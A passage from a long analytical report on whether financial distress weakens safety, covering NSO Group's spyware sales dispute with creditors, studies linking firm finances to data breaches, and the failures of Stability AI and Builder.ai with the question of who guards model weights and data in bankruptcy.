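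The creditors and BRG disagreed less than it seems. The creditors did not say that NSO should ignore its rules, and in its letters BRG did not rule out approving a sale after a proper review. But if every potential customer was risky, a thorough review might well have ruled them all out, and even a delay could have left NSO unable to pay its staff.

A source close to NSO gave Cheslow a different account, in which BRG wanted the company to close or to stop serving some existing customers. NSO believed it could not legally abandon a customer that had not misused the system. That concern was reasonable, but it is irrelevant to whether NSO should have accepted new customers.

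The owners were the cautious side, which is surprising because limited liability can tempt the owners of an indebted firm to gamble. The size of the debt may have changed their incentives. Suppose NSO was worth $300 million and the group owed $500 million. A contract that added $30 million to NSO's value would benefit only the creditors, because the owners would get nothing until the company was worth more than $500 million. A few risky sales could not raise its value that far, but they could involve the owners in another scandal. BRG had reportedly concluded that the Pegasus business was worth nothing, which would fit this explanation.

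The creditors had more to gain from new sales. By March 2022 the market price of their loans had fallen to about 45 cents on the dollar, so even modest revenue could have improved their chances of repayment. A sale to an abusive government would have brought in cash quickly, and other people would have borne most of the harm. This is consistent with the earlier finding that workplace safety worsened after creditors intervened.

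BRG may also have had other reasons to refuse. It wanted to separate Convexum from NSO before the scandal ruined both, and its managers might have worried about their own legal position if they approved a sale to a government that then spied on journalists. The refusal would be just as useful as a safeguard in either case, but another owner in the same financial position might have chosen differently.

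The collapse of Novalpina also seems to have damaged NSO's internal review. Three of the five members of the 2021 governance committee worked for Novalpina or owed their position to it, and Gizmodo described the committee as defunct by early 2022. The committee was supposed to judge risky sales, but it had stopped working when the company most wanted to make them. BRG controlled the holding company's board but not NSO's, and it lacked information it needed because NSO's managers would not show it the company's full accounts. The managers apparently had a legal reason, because Israel's defence ministry had to approve the release of classified information to a foreign investor.

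### Did the money trouble come first?

The order of events matters here because each side of the argument blamed a different cause for the crisis.

| When | Finances | Customers and scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Revenue of about $250 million | Researchers write to NSO about abuse of Pegasus in Mexico |
| 2019 | Buyout leaves the group with up to $500 million of debt | Attack on about 1,400 phones through WhatsApp; NSO adopts a human rights policy |
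| 2019 to 2021 | NSO gives up $80–100 million a year in revenue | NSO drops at least seven customers |
| July 2021 | New sales dry up | Pegasus Project |
| October to November 2021 | NSO may miss its payroll | Hulio proposes selling to risky clients; US blacklists NSO |
| December 2021 | Most of the cash is gone | Creditors press for sales and BRG refuses |

Customers were misusing NSO's Pegasus spyware long before the company was in financial distress. The *Spyware Litigation Tracker*, compiled by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, lists letters the group sent about the misuse in 2018 to NSO and its owner at the time. NSO's revenue was then near its peak, so a shortage of cash cannot explain why the company sold Pegasus to the customers who misused it.

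Pressure to increase revenue might explain why NSO sold to risky customers. A report published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that NSO's corporate structure tied its investors' returns to "ever-expanding surveillance sales". This is plausible, but almost any company with outside investors would face similar pressure, so it can't be used to tell NSO apart from a more careful competitor.

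Much of NSO's distress came from the Pegasus Project scandal, which was followed by months without sales and probably led to the payroll crisis. The US blacklisting cannot have caused that crisis, although some reports suggest that it did, because NSO was already short of cash by then. Globes dates the New York meeting to late October and the Financial Times dates it to November, but according to Gizmodo the meeting came before the blacklisting. The debt then left NSO's owners less able to wait for the scandal to pass.

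NSO's attempts to behave better also cost it money. Bloomberg's source said that since 2019 the company had dropped at least seven customers whose contracts were worth a combined $80 million to $100 million a year. That is 32% to 40% of its 2018 revenue, and more than the estimated interest on the debt. If NSO had kept those customers, it might have avoided its payroll crisis. An outsider who saw only the falling revenue would have had trouble telling whether NSO was enforcing its rules or losing business for other reasons.

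The figure may be unreliable because it came from an unnamed person while NSO was trying to sell itself to American funds, when looking principled would have helped the company. Some of the customers had probably become too embarrassing to keep. NSO itself estimated in 2021 that ending contracts had cost it over $100 million, but it did not say over what period, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

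The experience of Paragon, an Israeli competitor, suggests that a spyware company can limit its customers without getting into financial trouble. Paragon says it sells only to liberal democracies, and it contributed over $200 million to its group's revenue in the past year, according to Globes' *Cyberattack co Paragon agrees SPAC merger at $1.25b valuation*. It ended its service to the Italian government after a scandal over the surveillance of journalists and still seems to have met its business targets. Paragon also avoided the US blacklist. Candiru, an Israeli spyware firm that the US blacklisted on the same day as NSO, was later sold at a loss.

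The comparison is imperfect because Paragon may have won democratic customers that would have bought from NSO before the scandal. But it suggests that much of NSO's problem was the cost of changing its customers late. Unlike a company that starts with low-risk customers, one that drops risky customers later may have to replace a third of its income, and may be tempted to take those customers back when money runs short.

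### What happened to the risky sales

There is no public confirmation that NSO made the sales Hulio proposed. The company reported 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021 and 56 customers in 31 countries in 2023. The drop in countries makes it unlikely that NSO rushed to sell to anyone who would pay, but it could still have added a few risky customers while losing others. NSO said that reports of misuse fell significantly during 2022 and 2023 and credited its own compliance work, but fewer customers or spyware that was harder to detect could also explain the fall.

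Later cases of abuse do not settle the question either. In July 2026 The Hacker News reported Citizen Lab's finding that someone had repeatedly hacked the phone of Stelios Kouloglou with Pegasus while he sat on a European Parliament committee investigating spyware. Amnesty researchers found that two Serbian journalists had also received Pegasus links. These cases show that customers kept misusing Pegasus, but those customers might have bought it years before the crisis. To link the abuse to financial pressure, an investigator would need the date of each contract and the risk score NSO gave the customer.

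Hulio's plan to move Pegasus to American ownership partly succeeded, but without him. He had co-founded another company, Dream, in 2022. Jacobs reported in *Pegasus creator NSO Group reboots under new ownership, eyes US market* that a consortium led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds acquired NSO in November 2025 for an undisclosed price. David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman. He said NSO had become far more careful about licensing, and he hoped to win American police forces as customers.

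Panagiotopoulos suggests that American ownership might eventually make the blacklisting redundant, since the Entity List applies only to foreign companies. Unlike Hulio's proposal, the sale was public, and US officials could see that the product was the same. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024, and it was still on the list in June 2026, when Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) urged the government to keep the restrictions. A 2023 executive order limits federal agencies' use of commercial spyware. Even so, The Times reported in April 2026 that the CIA had used Pegasus in the rescue of an airman shot down in Iran, according to a headline on NEWSru.co.il's *Суд признал схему покупки NSO искусственной сделкой для уклонения от уплаты налога* (2026).

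A tax case weakens the idea that NSO's owners avoided rules only when they were desperate. In July 2026 an Israeli court ruled that an artificial loan structure had been used in an earlier purchase of NSO to avoid about $8.6 million in dividend tax. The structure allowed the owners to take about $86 million of profit out of Israel as loan repayments. With that much profit to distribute, the group did not need to avoid the tax to survive.

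### The WhatsApp case

The longest-running legal threat to NSO's finances was a lawsuit that WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, filed in October 2019 over the attack on 1,400 phones. A US court found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

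The jury's award equalled two-thirds of NSO's 2018 revenue, while the reduced sum was less than 2% of it. The injunction was the larger threat. CNA's *Meta to take legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* reports that NSO warned the injunction could put it out of business. NSO's appeal was still pending in May 2026. At Millstone, too, losing the ability to operate cost far more than any fine. The threat of such an order gives a company a strong reason to obey the law, but once a court imposes the order, a company that believes it cannot survive under it has just as clear a motive to evade it.

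Meta accused NSO of doing so and in June 2026 asked the court to hold the company in contempt, saying that WhatsApp had disrupted attempts linked to NSO to trick users into opening malicious links. A Meta investigator said he had found 23 new accounts with technical signatures that Meta associated with NSO's testing. On 16 October the judge refused the request because WhatsApp had not provided "clear and convincing evidence" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*).

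WhatsApp had withheld details of how it identified the accounts, because publishing them would help spyware companies avoid detection. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. The ruling therefore does not establish that NSO complied with the injunction, but a study of evasion would have to record this case as unproven, even though NSO had an obvious financial motive and WhatsApp was better placed than almost anyone to see what NSO was doing.

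## Data breaches: whether weaker companies are breached more often

When criminals break into a company's computers and steal customers' details, most US states require the company to tell the people affected. Thousands of these incidents are on record, so researchers can compare hacked companies with others instead of reconstructing one company's decisions. *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches* (2024) reviewed 203 empirical studies of the causes and consequences of corporate cybersecurity problems and described the field as fragmented by discipline.

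The best-known study of US companies found that financially weak companies suffer fewer breaches, the opposite of what would be expected if money trouble weakens security. But breach records are a poor measure of how well a company defends itself.

### Which companies suffer cyberattacks

Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018), in *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?*, started with 6,328 data breaches from 2005 to 2017 in the records of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group. They excluded breaches at governments, universities and charities, as well as those that didn't involve an outsider breaking in electronically, such as lost laptops and employees' mistakes. Matching the rest to companies on the main US stock exchanges left 307 attacks on 224 companies. A listed company had a 0.47% chance of suffering such an attack in a given year.

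*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used four versions of a statistical model to estimate how this chance varied with a company's earlier accounts. It presented the results shortly before the study appeared in the Journal of Financial Economics. Large companies, members of the Fortune 500, and companies with high market valuations or many intangible assets were attacked more often. The table shows the results most relevant to financial pressure.

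| Characteristic | Link with successful attacks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Higher return on assets | More attacks | Significant in three versions, but only at the 10% level |
| More debt | Fewer attacks | Significant in one version |
| Financial constraint | Fewer attacks | Significant in all four, twice only at the 10% level |
| Faster sales growth | Fewer attacks | Significant in three versions |
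| A board committee for risk | Fewer attacks | Significant at the 1% level in the one version that included it |

The most consistent result is for financial constraint. Kamiya and colleagues counted a company as constrained if it was in the top third of an index of difficulty in raising money. Their estimates imply that a constrained company has a 0.15% to 0.27% chance of an attack if it would otherwise have the average chance of 0.47%.

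The evidence on profit and debt is weaker. Hacked companies had more debt than others, but they were also much larger. Once the researchers allowed for size and other differences, companies with more debt suffered slightly fewer attacks. Companies whose sales grew slowly suffered more attacks, and this is the only result that fits the idea that struggling companies are easier to hack.

These results provide little evidence about financial distress. Almost none of the hacked companies were even financially constrained, let alone distressed. The sample also left out every private company, so it would not have included Universal Meditech or NSO.

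The link with risk committees suggests that management matters as well as money. Having a committee may only be a sign that the board takes security seriously, since committees don't fix software themselves. But Kamiya and colleagues found that other board features, including size and the share of outside directors, did not predict attacks, so good governance in general seems unlikely to explain the link.

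Newer data show a similar preference for prominent victims. Jin Peng, a finance professor at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), and three co-authors examined 1,014 breaches at US companies between 2021 and 2024. According to UCCS's *How data breaches inform company methods and policies*, repeat breaches were more likely at large companies and at those that spent more on research, equipment and advertising. Peng's team thought that valuable trade secrets and well-known names attracted hackers to these companies. Companies that spend this much are unlikely to be short of money, although some fast-growing ones spend heavily while making losses.

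### Why breach counts mislead

A breach enters the records only if someone attacks the company, the attack succeeds, and the company discovers and discloses it. Weak finances could affect each of these steps differently, so a financially weaker company could have much worse defences but fewer recorded breaches.

| | Financially strong company | Financially weak company |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attack in a year | 40% | 10% |
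| Chance that the attack succeeds | 5% | 12% |
| Chance that the company discovers and discloses it | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of a recorded breach in a year | 1.8% | 0.7% |

An attack on the weak company is more than twice as likely to succeed, but a researcher who counted only breaches would conclude that this company was safer. Kamiya and colleagues could not separate how often companies were attacked from how often attacks succeeded, because no data existed on failed attacks. They had thought that hackers might prefer either companies with valuable information or companies with poor defences. Their results are consistent with the first possibility, but do not show that financially constrained companies have good defences.

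Breach records also omit intrusions that nobody noticed, and a company that has cut its security staff will probably miss more of them. Airlines' incident reports have a similar weakness. Among detected attacks, the 40 with known dates took companies an average of 47 days to notice. Kamiya and colleagues checked their records against news coverage for 2012 and found that they included 17 of the 18 attacks journalists had reported, but this check could not reveal attacks that the victims had not noticed.

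For sensitive technology, the biggest gap in the data comes from what companies have to disclose. Kamiya and colleagues counted only thefts of personal information, because those were the thefts state laws required companies to report. If a hacker had copied a reactor design or the code of a spyware product but no personal details, the theft would not have been in the data. A company with few customers but dangerous designs could therefore have terrible security and no recorded breaches.

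The 2018 paper also contains a simple model of how much a company should spend on defence. Let *p* be the chance of a successful attack, *C* the cost of one to the company, and *A/p* the cost of keeping the chance down to *p*. Halving the chance of an attack then doubles the cost of defence. The company minimises

*A/p + pC*

and the best choice is *p = √(A/C)*. If *A* is $10,000 and a breach would cost $1 million, the company spends $100,000 and accepts a 10% chance of a breach.

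Kamiya and colleagues did not apply the model to companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, but it is easy to combine with Shavell's argument. A company worth only $250,000 cannot lose $1 million, so it sets *C* at $250,000. It then spends $50,000 and accepts a 20% chance of a breach. The model therefore predicts weaker defences at poorer companies, but it does not predict more breaches there because it leaves out the hacker's choice of victim.

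### Looking at defences directly

A better study would measure the defences themselves. It could record how many known software flaws a company has left unpatched and for how long, or hire testers to try to break in. It could also use commercial security ratings, which are based on what can be observed from the internet, such as badly configured servers and signs of malicious software. These ratings do not require the company's cooperation or rely on its answers to a questionnaire, which could conceal problems.

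Doś, Flori and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of cybersecurity performance in corporations*, used ratings from the cybersecurity ratings firm BitSight for 1,211 companies in the United States, Europe and China in 2022. About 44% had the top rating, "advanced", and the rest were "intermediate". Companies with more debt were less likely to have the top rating. By the paper's estimates, raising a company's debt from 57% of shareholders' equity (the sample median) to 122% (a level that a quarter of the companies exceeded) would lower its chance of a top rating from 44% to roughly 38%.

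Debt was associated with worse ratings in this study but not with more breaches in Kamiya and colleagues' study. This would be expected if debt weakens a company's defences and hackers look for richer victims. The two studies cover different companies and years, though, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Doś and colleagues offer several explanations for the link with debt. Interest payments may leave less money for security. Shareholders may be reluctant to pay for security when much of the benefit goes to lenders, who are more likely to be repaid if the company avoids a disaster. Managers who are comfortable with heavy debt may also be comfortable with other risks.

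However, more profitable companies, measured by return on equity, had worse ratings, which Doś and colleagues attribute partly to overconfidence and weaker scrutiny from shareholders. Loss-making companies tended to have better ratings, even though many were in serious trouble. A quarter of the companies in the sample lost more than 36% of their equity in a year. Healthcare companies made up 38% of the sample, and some of the loss-making ones may have been young companies with few computers connected to the internet, which would give BitSight less to find fault with.

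BitSight includes publicly disclosed breaches in its scores, so the ratings share some of the problems of counting breaches. Doś and colleagues also excluded companies with the lowest rating because there were too few of them, so the study compares only good security with fair security. Because they had data from a single year, they could not tell whether the debt came before the weak security.

Two other kinds of study come closer to measuring how managers spend money. Doś and colleagues cite work by Makridis and Liu, who found that more productive companies tended to have fewer vulnerabilities, perhaps because they could hire better staff. Zhang Liandong, an accounting professor at Singapore Management University (SMU), and three colleagues studied data breaches at US companies between 2005 and 2017. According to SMU's summary, managers who cut discretionary spending to "meet or beat short-term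 earnings targets" were to blame. Caskey and Ozel found that the same behaviour contributed to some workplace injuries.

Figures on security budgets are easier to obtain than lists of unpatched systems, but harder to interpret. eSecurity Planet's *Cybersecurity Budget Growth Hits Five-Year Low as Economic Pressures Mount* warns that tighter budgets leave teams understaffed and delay their projects. However, slower growth is not a cut, and an industry-wide figure cannot show whether the companies under the most pressure limited their spending the most. As with maintenance at nuclear plants, high spending does not necessarily mean good protection, since a company may have a large budget because it has just been hacked.

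### Hospitals

Hospitals seem a good place to look for the effect of money trouble on security, because old equipment is an obvious link between the two. FDD (2026), a comment from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that many infusion pumps and imaging systems run software that no longer receives security updates, so hospitals have no patch to install when someone discovers a new flaw. Replacing a device may be expensive and disruptive, and a hospital that cannot raise the money may have to keep using it. This is financial constraint rather than distress. An inspector could check for such devices by comparing the hospital's inventory with a list of unsupported software.

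Breaches are a less reliable sign of financial trouble, even at hospitals. Clement (2023), in *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals*, matched merger records with breaches reported to the US health department from 2010 to 2022. Breaches more than doubled at the hospitals involved in the two years after a merger. If struggling hospitals are more likely to seek a buyer, a study that ignored mergers could mistake the effect of a merger for the effect of weak finances. Breaches also rose at the buyers, which presumably had money to spend, so a likelier explanation than weak finances is that combining two organisations' computer systems creates confusion and new ways for attackers to get in.

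Money trouble can also make a breach more damaging without making it more likely. *Hospital cyberattacks are now a credit risk*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an August 2026 analysis in which the rating agency Fitch identified hospitals with little cash and thin margins as the most likely to have their credit rating affected by a breach. This is not evidence that hackers get into these hospitals more often.

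### Which came first, the breach or the money trouble

The retailer Target was profitable before hackers stole personal information about 70 million of its customers between 27 November and 15 December 2013. It earned $5.52 billion before interest and tax in the four quarters before the breach and $3.94 billion in the next four. The breach may not explain all of this $1.58 billion fall, since Target reported $292 million in related expenses.

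Larger samples also show companies' finances weakening after a breach. Kamiya and colleagues (2020) compared companies that had lost customers' financial information with similar companies that had not been hacked, over the three years before and after each attack. The hacked companies' credit ratings fell by about a third of a step on the rating scale relative to the others. Their equity also fell by 3.8 percentage points as a share of assets. Keefe and Boasiako (2021), in *Data breaches and firm credit risk*, likewise found more downgrades, lower sales and greater financial distress after breaches.

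This financial damage could lead to a second breach if the company responds by cutting security, but the evidence on how companies respond is mixed. *The Influence of Data Breach Disclosures on R&D* (Singh, Rana and colleagues, 2025) examined 928 disclosures and found that companies then spent a smaller share of sales on research, especially in high-technology industries. Peng's team found that companies with repeated breaches usually increased spending on research, advertising or both, and generally invested more in cybersecurity. Cuts to research may help pay for better security, so they are not a sign that protection has got worse.

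Cause and effect are harder to separate in bankruptcies. National Public Data, which sold personal records for background checks, sought bankruptcy protection after a huge breach. A spokesperson quoted in InformationWeek's *Big Breach Sends National Public Data to Bankruptcy* said that the resulting investigations and regulators' demands had overwhelmed the company. The breach came before the bankruptcy, but earlier financial weakness could still have helped cause the breach. On Shavell's reasoning, a company too small to survive a breach would have underinvested in security from the start. Checking this would require National Public Data's accounts and security records from before the breach.

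The US units of vodka maker Stoli Group filed for bankruptcy in late November 2024 and partly blamed a cyberattack that August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Breaches Are Increasing Business Insolvency Risks*. Three months is a short time for a healthy business to fail, so the company may already have been in trouble. Managers of a bankrupt company also have a reason to blame hackers instead of their own decisions. Bloomberg Government reports that more bankrupt companies are citing breaches, which could mean that breaches are ruining more companies or have become a more convenient excuse.

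## Stability AI and Builder.ai: AI companies that ran out of cash

National Public Data had a huge breach before it went bankrupt. Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to help businesses build apps, also left customers' files exposed before it failed, but its finances were already weaker than they looked. Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, stopped paying some of its bills in 2023 but survived. When a company like Stability runs out of money, somebody still has to protect its users' data and its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

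### Stability AI's unpaid bills

In autumn 2022, investors put $101 million into Stability AI and valued it at $1 billion, according to The Decoder. The company spent the money quickly because training models requires a lot of rented computing power. *Instability at Stability AI* reports that the company projected revenue of $11 million and costs of $153 million for 2023.

Stability AI expected computing costs of $99 million for the year, nine times its projected revenue, according to an internal forecast from October 2023 that Forbes obtained and Data Center Dynamics summarised. The company had underpaid Amazon's cloud division by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million it owed for August. It also owed $1 million to Google and $600,000 to the cloud company CoreWeave.

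Several executives and other important employees left, and the chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in March 2024. In June, Stability AI (2024) announced new investors and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju. The Wall Street Journal put the investment at $80 million and reported that suppliers had agreed to forgive more than $100 million of debt, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). That December, Akkaraju told a Fortune (2024) conference that the company had no debt and that business was growing at a triple-digit rate. He would not disclose its revenue, so the growth may have been from a low base.

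Computing made up about 65% of Stability's projected costs. Dismissing a few safety researchers would have saved little by comparison, while delaying payment to Amazon immediately saved millions of dollars. A cash shortage at an AI developer may therefore hurt its suppliers before it hurts its safety work. But employees can also quit when they lose confidence in a company, and managers cannot choose which ones leave, so a developer could lose most of its safety team without deciding to cut it.

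To find out whether this happened at Stability, an investigator would need to know how many of the people who left worked on safety, and whether the company tested its models less thoroughly after it began missing payments. The same information from late 2022, when Stability had plenty of cash, would be just as important. If the company was already careless then, its later cash shortage cannot have been the original cause, just as it was not at NSO.

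Weight theft was a smaller concern at Stability AI than it would be at a company that keeps its models secret. Stability says people have downloaded Stable Diffusion models more than 350 million times. If the company had closed in 2023, those copies would have remained in use, and no court or creditor could have recalled them.

### Builder.ai's open database

Builder.ai held a lot of other companies' information, but it did not train the main models it relied on. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* reports that the company used OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude to generate code.

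Security researcher Jeremiah Fowler's *Development Platform Builder.ai Exposed Over 1.2 TB of Data* describes a Builder.ai database he found that anyone could open without a password. It contained about 3 million records, including 337,434 invoices, as well as confidentiality agreements with customers' names and email addresses. Two documents contained secret keys to other storage systems. Fowler warned the company on 28 October, but the database stayed open until 27 November. When he wrote again to say it was still open, the company blamed "complexities with dependent systems". SiliconANGLE's *Database belonging to Builder.ai found exposing 1.29TB and 3M+ records* (2024) appeared that December, about five months before the company announced its insolvency.

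Builder.ai did not look distressed at the time. It had raised $250 million in 2023 and borrowed $50 million from the lender Viola Credit in 2024. In May 2025 its chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, said that Viola had seized $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving $5 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025). Builder.ai filed for bankruptcy in the United States in early June.

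Creditors seized Builder.ai's accounts partly because the company had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025). TechInformed reports that the company cut its estimate from $220 million to $55 million. Builder.ai was therefore probably already under financial pressure when Fowler wrote to it, with sales far below what it had led its lenders to expect.

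Accounts differ on how the figures came to be wrong. Bloomberg's sources said Builder.ai had faked deals with an Indian company, VerSe, to inflate its sales. By October 2025, US investigators were pursuing a criminal case and had demanded a former finance chief's communications with the company's auditor, according to Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025).

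Some of Builder.ai's early investors hired a forensic firm, MZM Analytics, which disagreed. *कैसे डूबा Builder.ai?*, a report by the Indian news channel Aaj Tak, says MZM reviewed more than 13,000 messages along with contracts and other documents. MZM found faults in the accounting but concluded that the two companies had done real work for each other. It blamed the collapse on a debt to another company, Talkdesk. MZM said that the new chief executive knew about this debt in December 2024, that lenders did not hear of it for months, and that the late disclosure broke the terms of the loan.

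Both accounts imply that Builder.ai's finances were worse than its lenders believed. An outsider who used the lenders' figures to decide which companies to check for weak security would have passed over Builder.ai. Viola had lent the company $50 million and had a strong reason to examine its books, so a security inspector would probably not have judged its finances more accurately.

The link between the money trouble and the open database is weak. Fowler did not know how long the database had been open, or whether Builder.ai or a contractor managed it. He also found a similar open database, with 3.6 million records, at another app builder, Passion.io, according to TechRadar's *More than 3 million records, 12TB of data exposed*. *DeepSeek exposes sensitive data due to security oversight* reports that the security firm Wiz found over a million lines of exposed data at the Chinese AI developer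 DeepSeek, including users' chats and software keys. Wiz's researchers connected the need for better security to the rapid growth of companies like DeepSeek, which fits the rise in injuries at metal mines during booms.

Builder.ai took a month to close the database, and that delay is more suspicious than the original mistake. A shortage of engineers could explain the delay, but so could a badly designed system that would have been just as hard to fix at a richer company. Poor management could explain both the delay and the unreliable accounts. Staffing records for the autumn of 2024 would help to distinguish between these explanations.

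### After the staff have gone

StartupTalky's *Builder.ai Bankruptcy* reports that when Builder.ai collapsed, it dismissed its employees and locked clients out of their own code and data. The report relies partly on a client who had paid $65,000, so it is weak evidence of how many others were locked out. But clients who cannot reach their data also cannot delete it, and they have to trust whoever controls the servers.

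In Britain it was unclear who that was. Two months after the American filing, the company had still not appointed administrators in the UK, according to BusinessCloud (2025). About 200 former employees therefore lacked the case number they needed to claim redundancy support from the government. The people who best understood the company's systems now had a grievance and may still have had working passwords.

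A similar gap opened at iLearningEngines, an American company that sold AI-based training software. In December 2024 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which normally leaves managers in charge while they reorganise the business. The company could not find a lender to fund the process and dismissed all its employees on 14 February 2025, according to ElevenFlo. The court did not convert the case to a Chapter 7 liquidation, with a trustee in control, until 6 March, so the company had no employees and no trustee for 20 days.

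The company may have had little customer data to protect, because prosecutors allege that executives fabricated at least 90% of its reported 2023 revenue (Stempel, *Ex-CFO, ex-CEO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud*). At a developer with valuable secret weights, though, 20 days would be ample time to copy them.

### Who controls the weights

US courts have had almost no chance to decide how bankruptcy law applies to AI models. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the Builder.ai case did little to settle this question because it was mainly about alleged fraud. In general, though, bankruptcy law clearly makes nearly everything a bankrupt company owns part of the estate used to repay its creditors.

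Whether the estate includes any weights depends on how the company built its product. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, distinguishes companies that hold their own trained models from those that pay to use someone else's. In its use of GPT and Claude, Builder.ai belonged to the second group. Its failure gave nobody control over those models, because their weights stayed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

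If the law protects a developer's own weights, it usually protects them as trade secrets. According to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, that protection depends on whether the company took reasonable steps to keep them secret. This should give creditors a reason to pay for security, since weights that the law no longer protects will sell for less. Baker Donelson also says that distressed companies have often cut security spending and staff, but gives no figures.

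A bankrupt company's estate can usually sell its assets free of earlier debts and claims. Creditors want the highest price, but the highest bidder for a powerful model may not be the safest owner. *Preventing Foreign Adversaries from Exfiltrating National Security Technologies Through Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2020) argues that foreign investors can use bankruptcies to get around US restrictions on buying sensitive technology. Its example is Molycorp's 2017 bankruptcy auction, in which a Chinese company won the mining rights to the only rare earth mine in the United States.

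In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, the first time it had applied export controls to an AI model, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Officials could presumably use similar powers to stop a bankrupt developer from selling its weights abroad. But they would have to know about the sale and recognise the danger in time, which may be unlikely with a small company.

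Customers' personal data has more specific protection. If a sale would break the privacy policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy, the court can approve it only after appointing an ombudsman to examine it. The ombudsman cannot veto the sale, as Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* points out, but the judge must consider the ombudsman's report. When the genetic testing company 23andMe tried to sell millions of customers' data in 2025, the court held that state privacy laws still applied, and eventually approved a sale to a non-profit linked to the company's founder. The Bankruptcy Code has no equivalent official to advise a judge on whether a model is too dangerous to sell.

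The company's internal messages may also be for sale. Spencer Fane describes a growing market for failed companies' chat archives, engineering records and emails, which other developers want as training data. An advanced AI developer's archive might show a buyer how to train a similar model or get around the developer's safeguards, even if the buyer didn't acquire the weights.

Legal doubts can also reduce a model's value. The licences for its training data may end when the developer becomes insolvent, and courts have not decided whether anyone may keep using the model afterwards. A buyer could face copyright claims for using the model if the developer copied training data without permission. If these doubts make the model nearly worthless to buyers, creditors will have little reason to pay to guard it, even though it would be just as useful to a thief.

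Model weights are in some ways easier to deal with than the microbes in Reedley, because they do not thaw when the power goes off and deleting them costs almost nothing. But deletion works only if every copy is gone. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so a trustee who finds them there cannot be sure that nobody else has them.

### Proposals for keeping weights safe

Some customers now ask AI suppliers to place a copy of the model's weights in escrow, according to Baker Donelson. An independent custodian holds the copy and releases it if the supplier becomes insolvent. This protects customers who depend on the model, but it makes theft more likely because the weights can be stolen from two places. If the custodian releases the weights to several customers, each of them must also keep its copy secure.

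A developer can avoid making a new copy if the aim is only to preserve the model, for instance so that investigators can study it later. It can use cryptographic methods to prove at intervals that it still has the file, without showing the file to anyone. An auditor would first have to confirm that the file contained the model. The proof would not show that the company had kept the file secret, and a company with no staff or servers could not keep providing proofs.

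New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* proposes something more drastic, a federal agency modelled on the one that takes over failed American banks. The agency could step in when an important AI company was failing or likely to fail, keep it running without interruption, and freeze its code, data and weights. A failed developer would become a public research institute, and academic and non-profit researchers could use its models under safety rules. The industry would pay for the system through a tax on computing and through insurance premiums, with higher rates for companies that had dangerous models or poor safety records.

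Early intervention would help prevent gaps like the one that left iLearningEngines without staff or a trustee. Risk-based premiums could also encourage companies to be careful before they got into trouble, as compulsory insurance seems to have done for oil drillers in Texas. But the agency would cover only large or hard-to-replace companies, and a small developer can also have a dangerous model.

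The plan also gives preservation priority over secrecy. The agency could override an insolvent company's instructions to destroy its weights, even where destruction was the safest choice. Giving outside researchers access would increase the number of people who could leak or steal the weights, although strict controls might keep that risk small.

Owners and executives would have a strong reason to hide financial trouble from such an agency, because in a takeover owners would lose all their shares and executives could have to return bonuses from the previous five years. The agency would therefore need its own way to check a company's accounts, since Builder.ai's lenders apparently did not learn the truth until it was too late to save the company.

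## OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals: large revenues and larger commitments

Builder.ai's lenders relied on sales figures that turned out to be badly wrong. Outsiders have better information about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, and much of what outsiders know about its finances comes from journalists' anonymous sources. Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Neither is close to missing a payroll, but each has promised to spend far more on computing than it now earns and will need fast growth or new investors to keep those promises.

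### What the two companies earn and owe

Anthropic's figures in the table come from its amended prospectus, as summarised in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from two Wall Street Journal reports. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) relays the report on OpenAI's results, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) carries the report on its cash and commitments.

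| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion (prospectus) | About $10 billion (press report) |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion (prospectus) | $10.9 billion (press report) |
| Operating loss as a share of revenue | 3% | 109% |
| Money held at the end of September | $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments (prospectus) | More than $130 billion on its balance sheet (company statement) |
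| Spending commitments | About $895 billion, including $69.8 billion due within a year (prospectus) | About $750 billion by the end of the decade (press report) |

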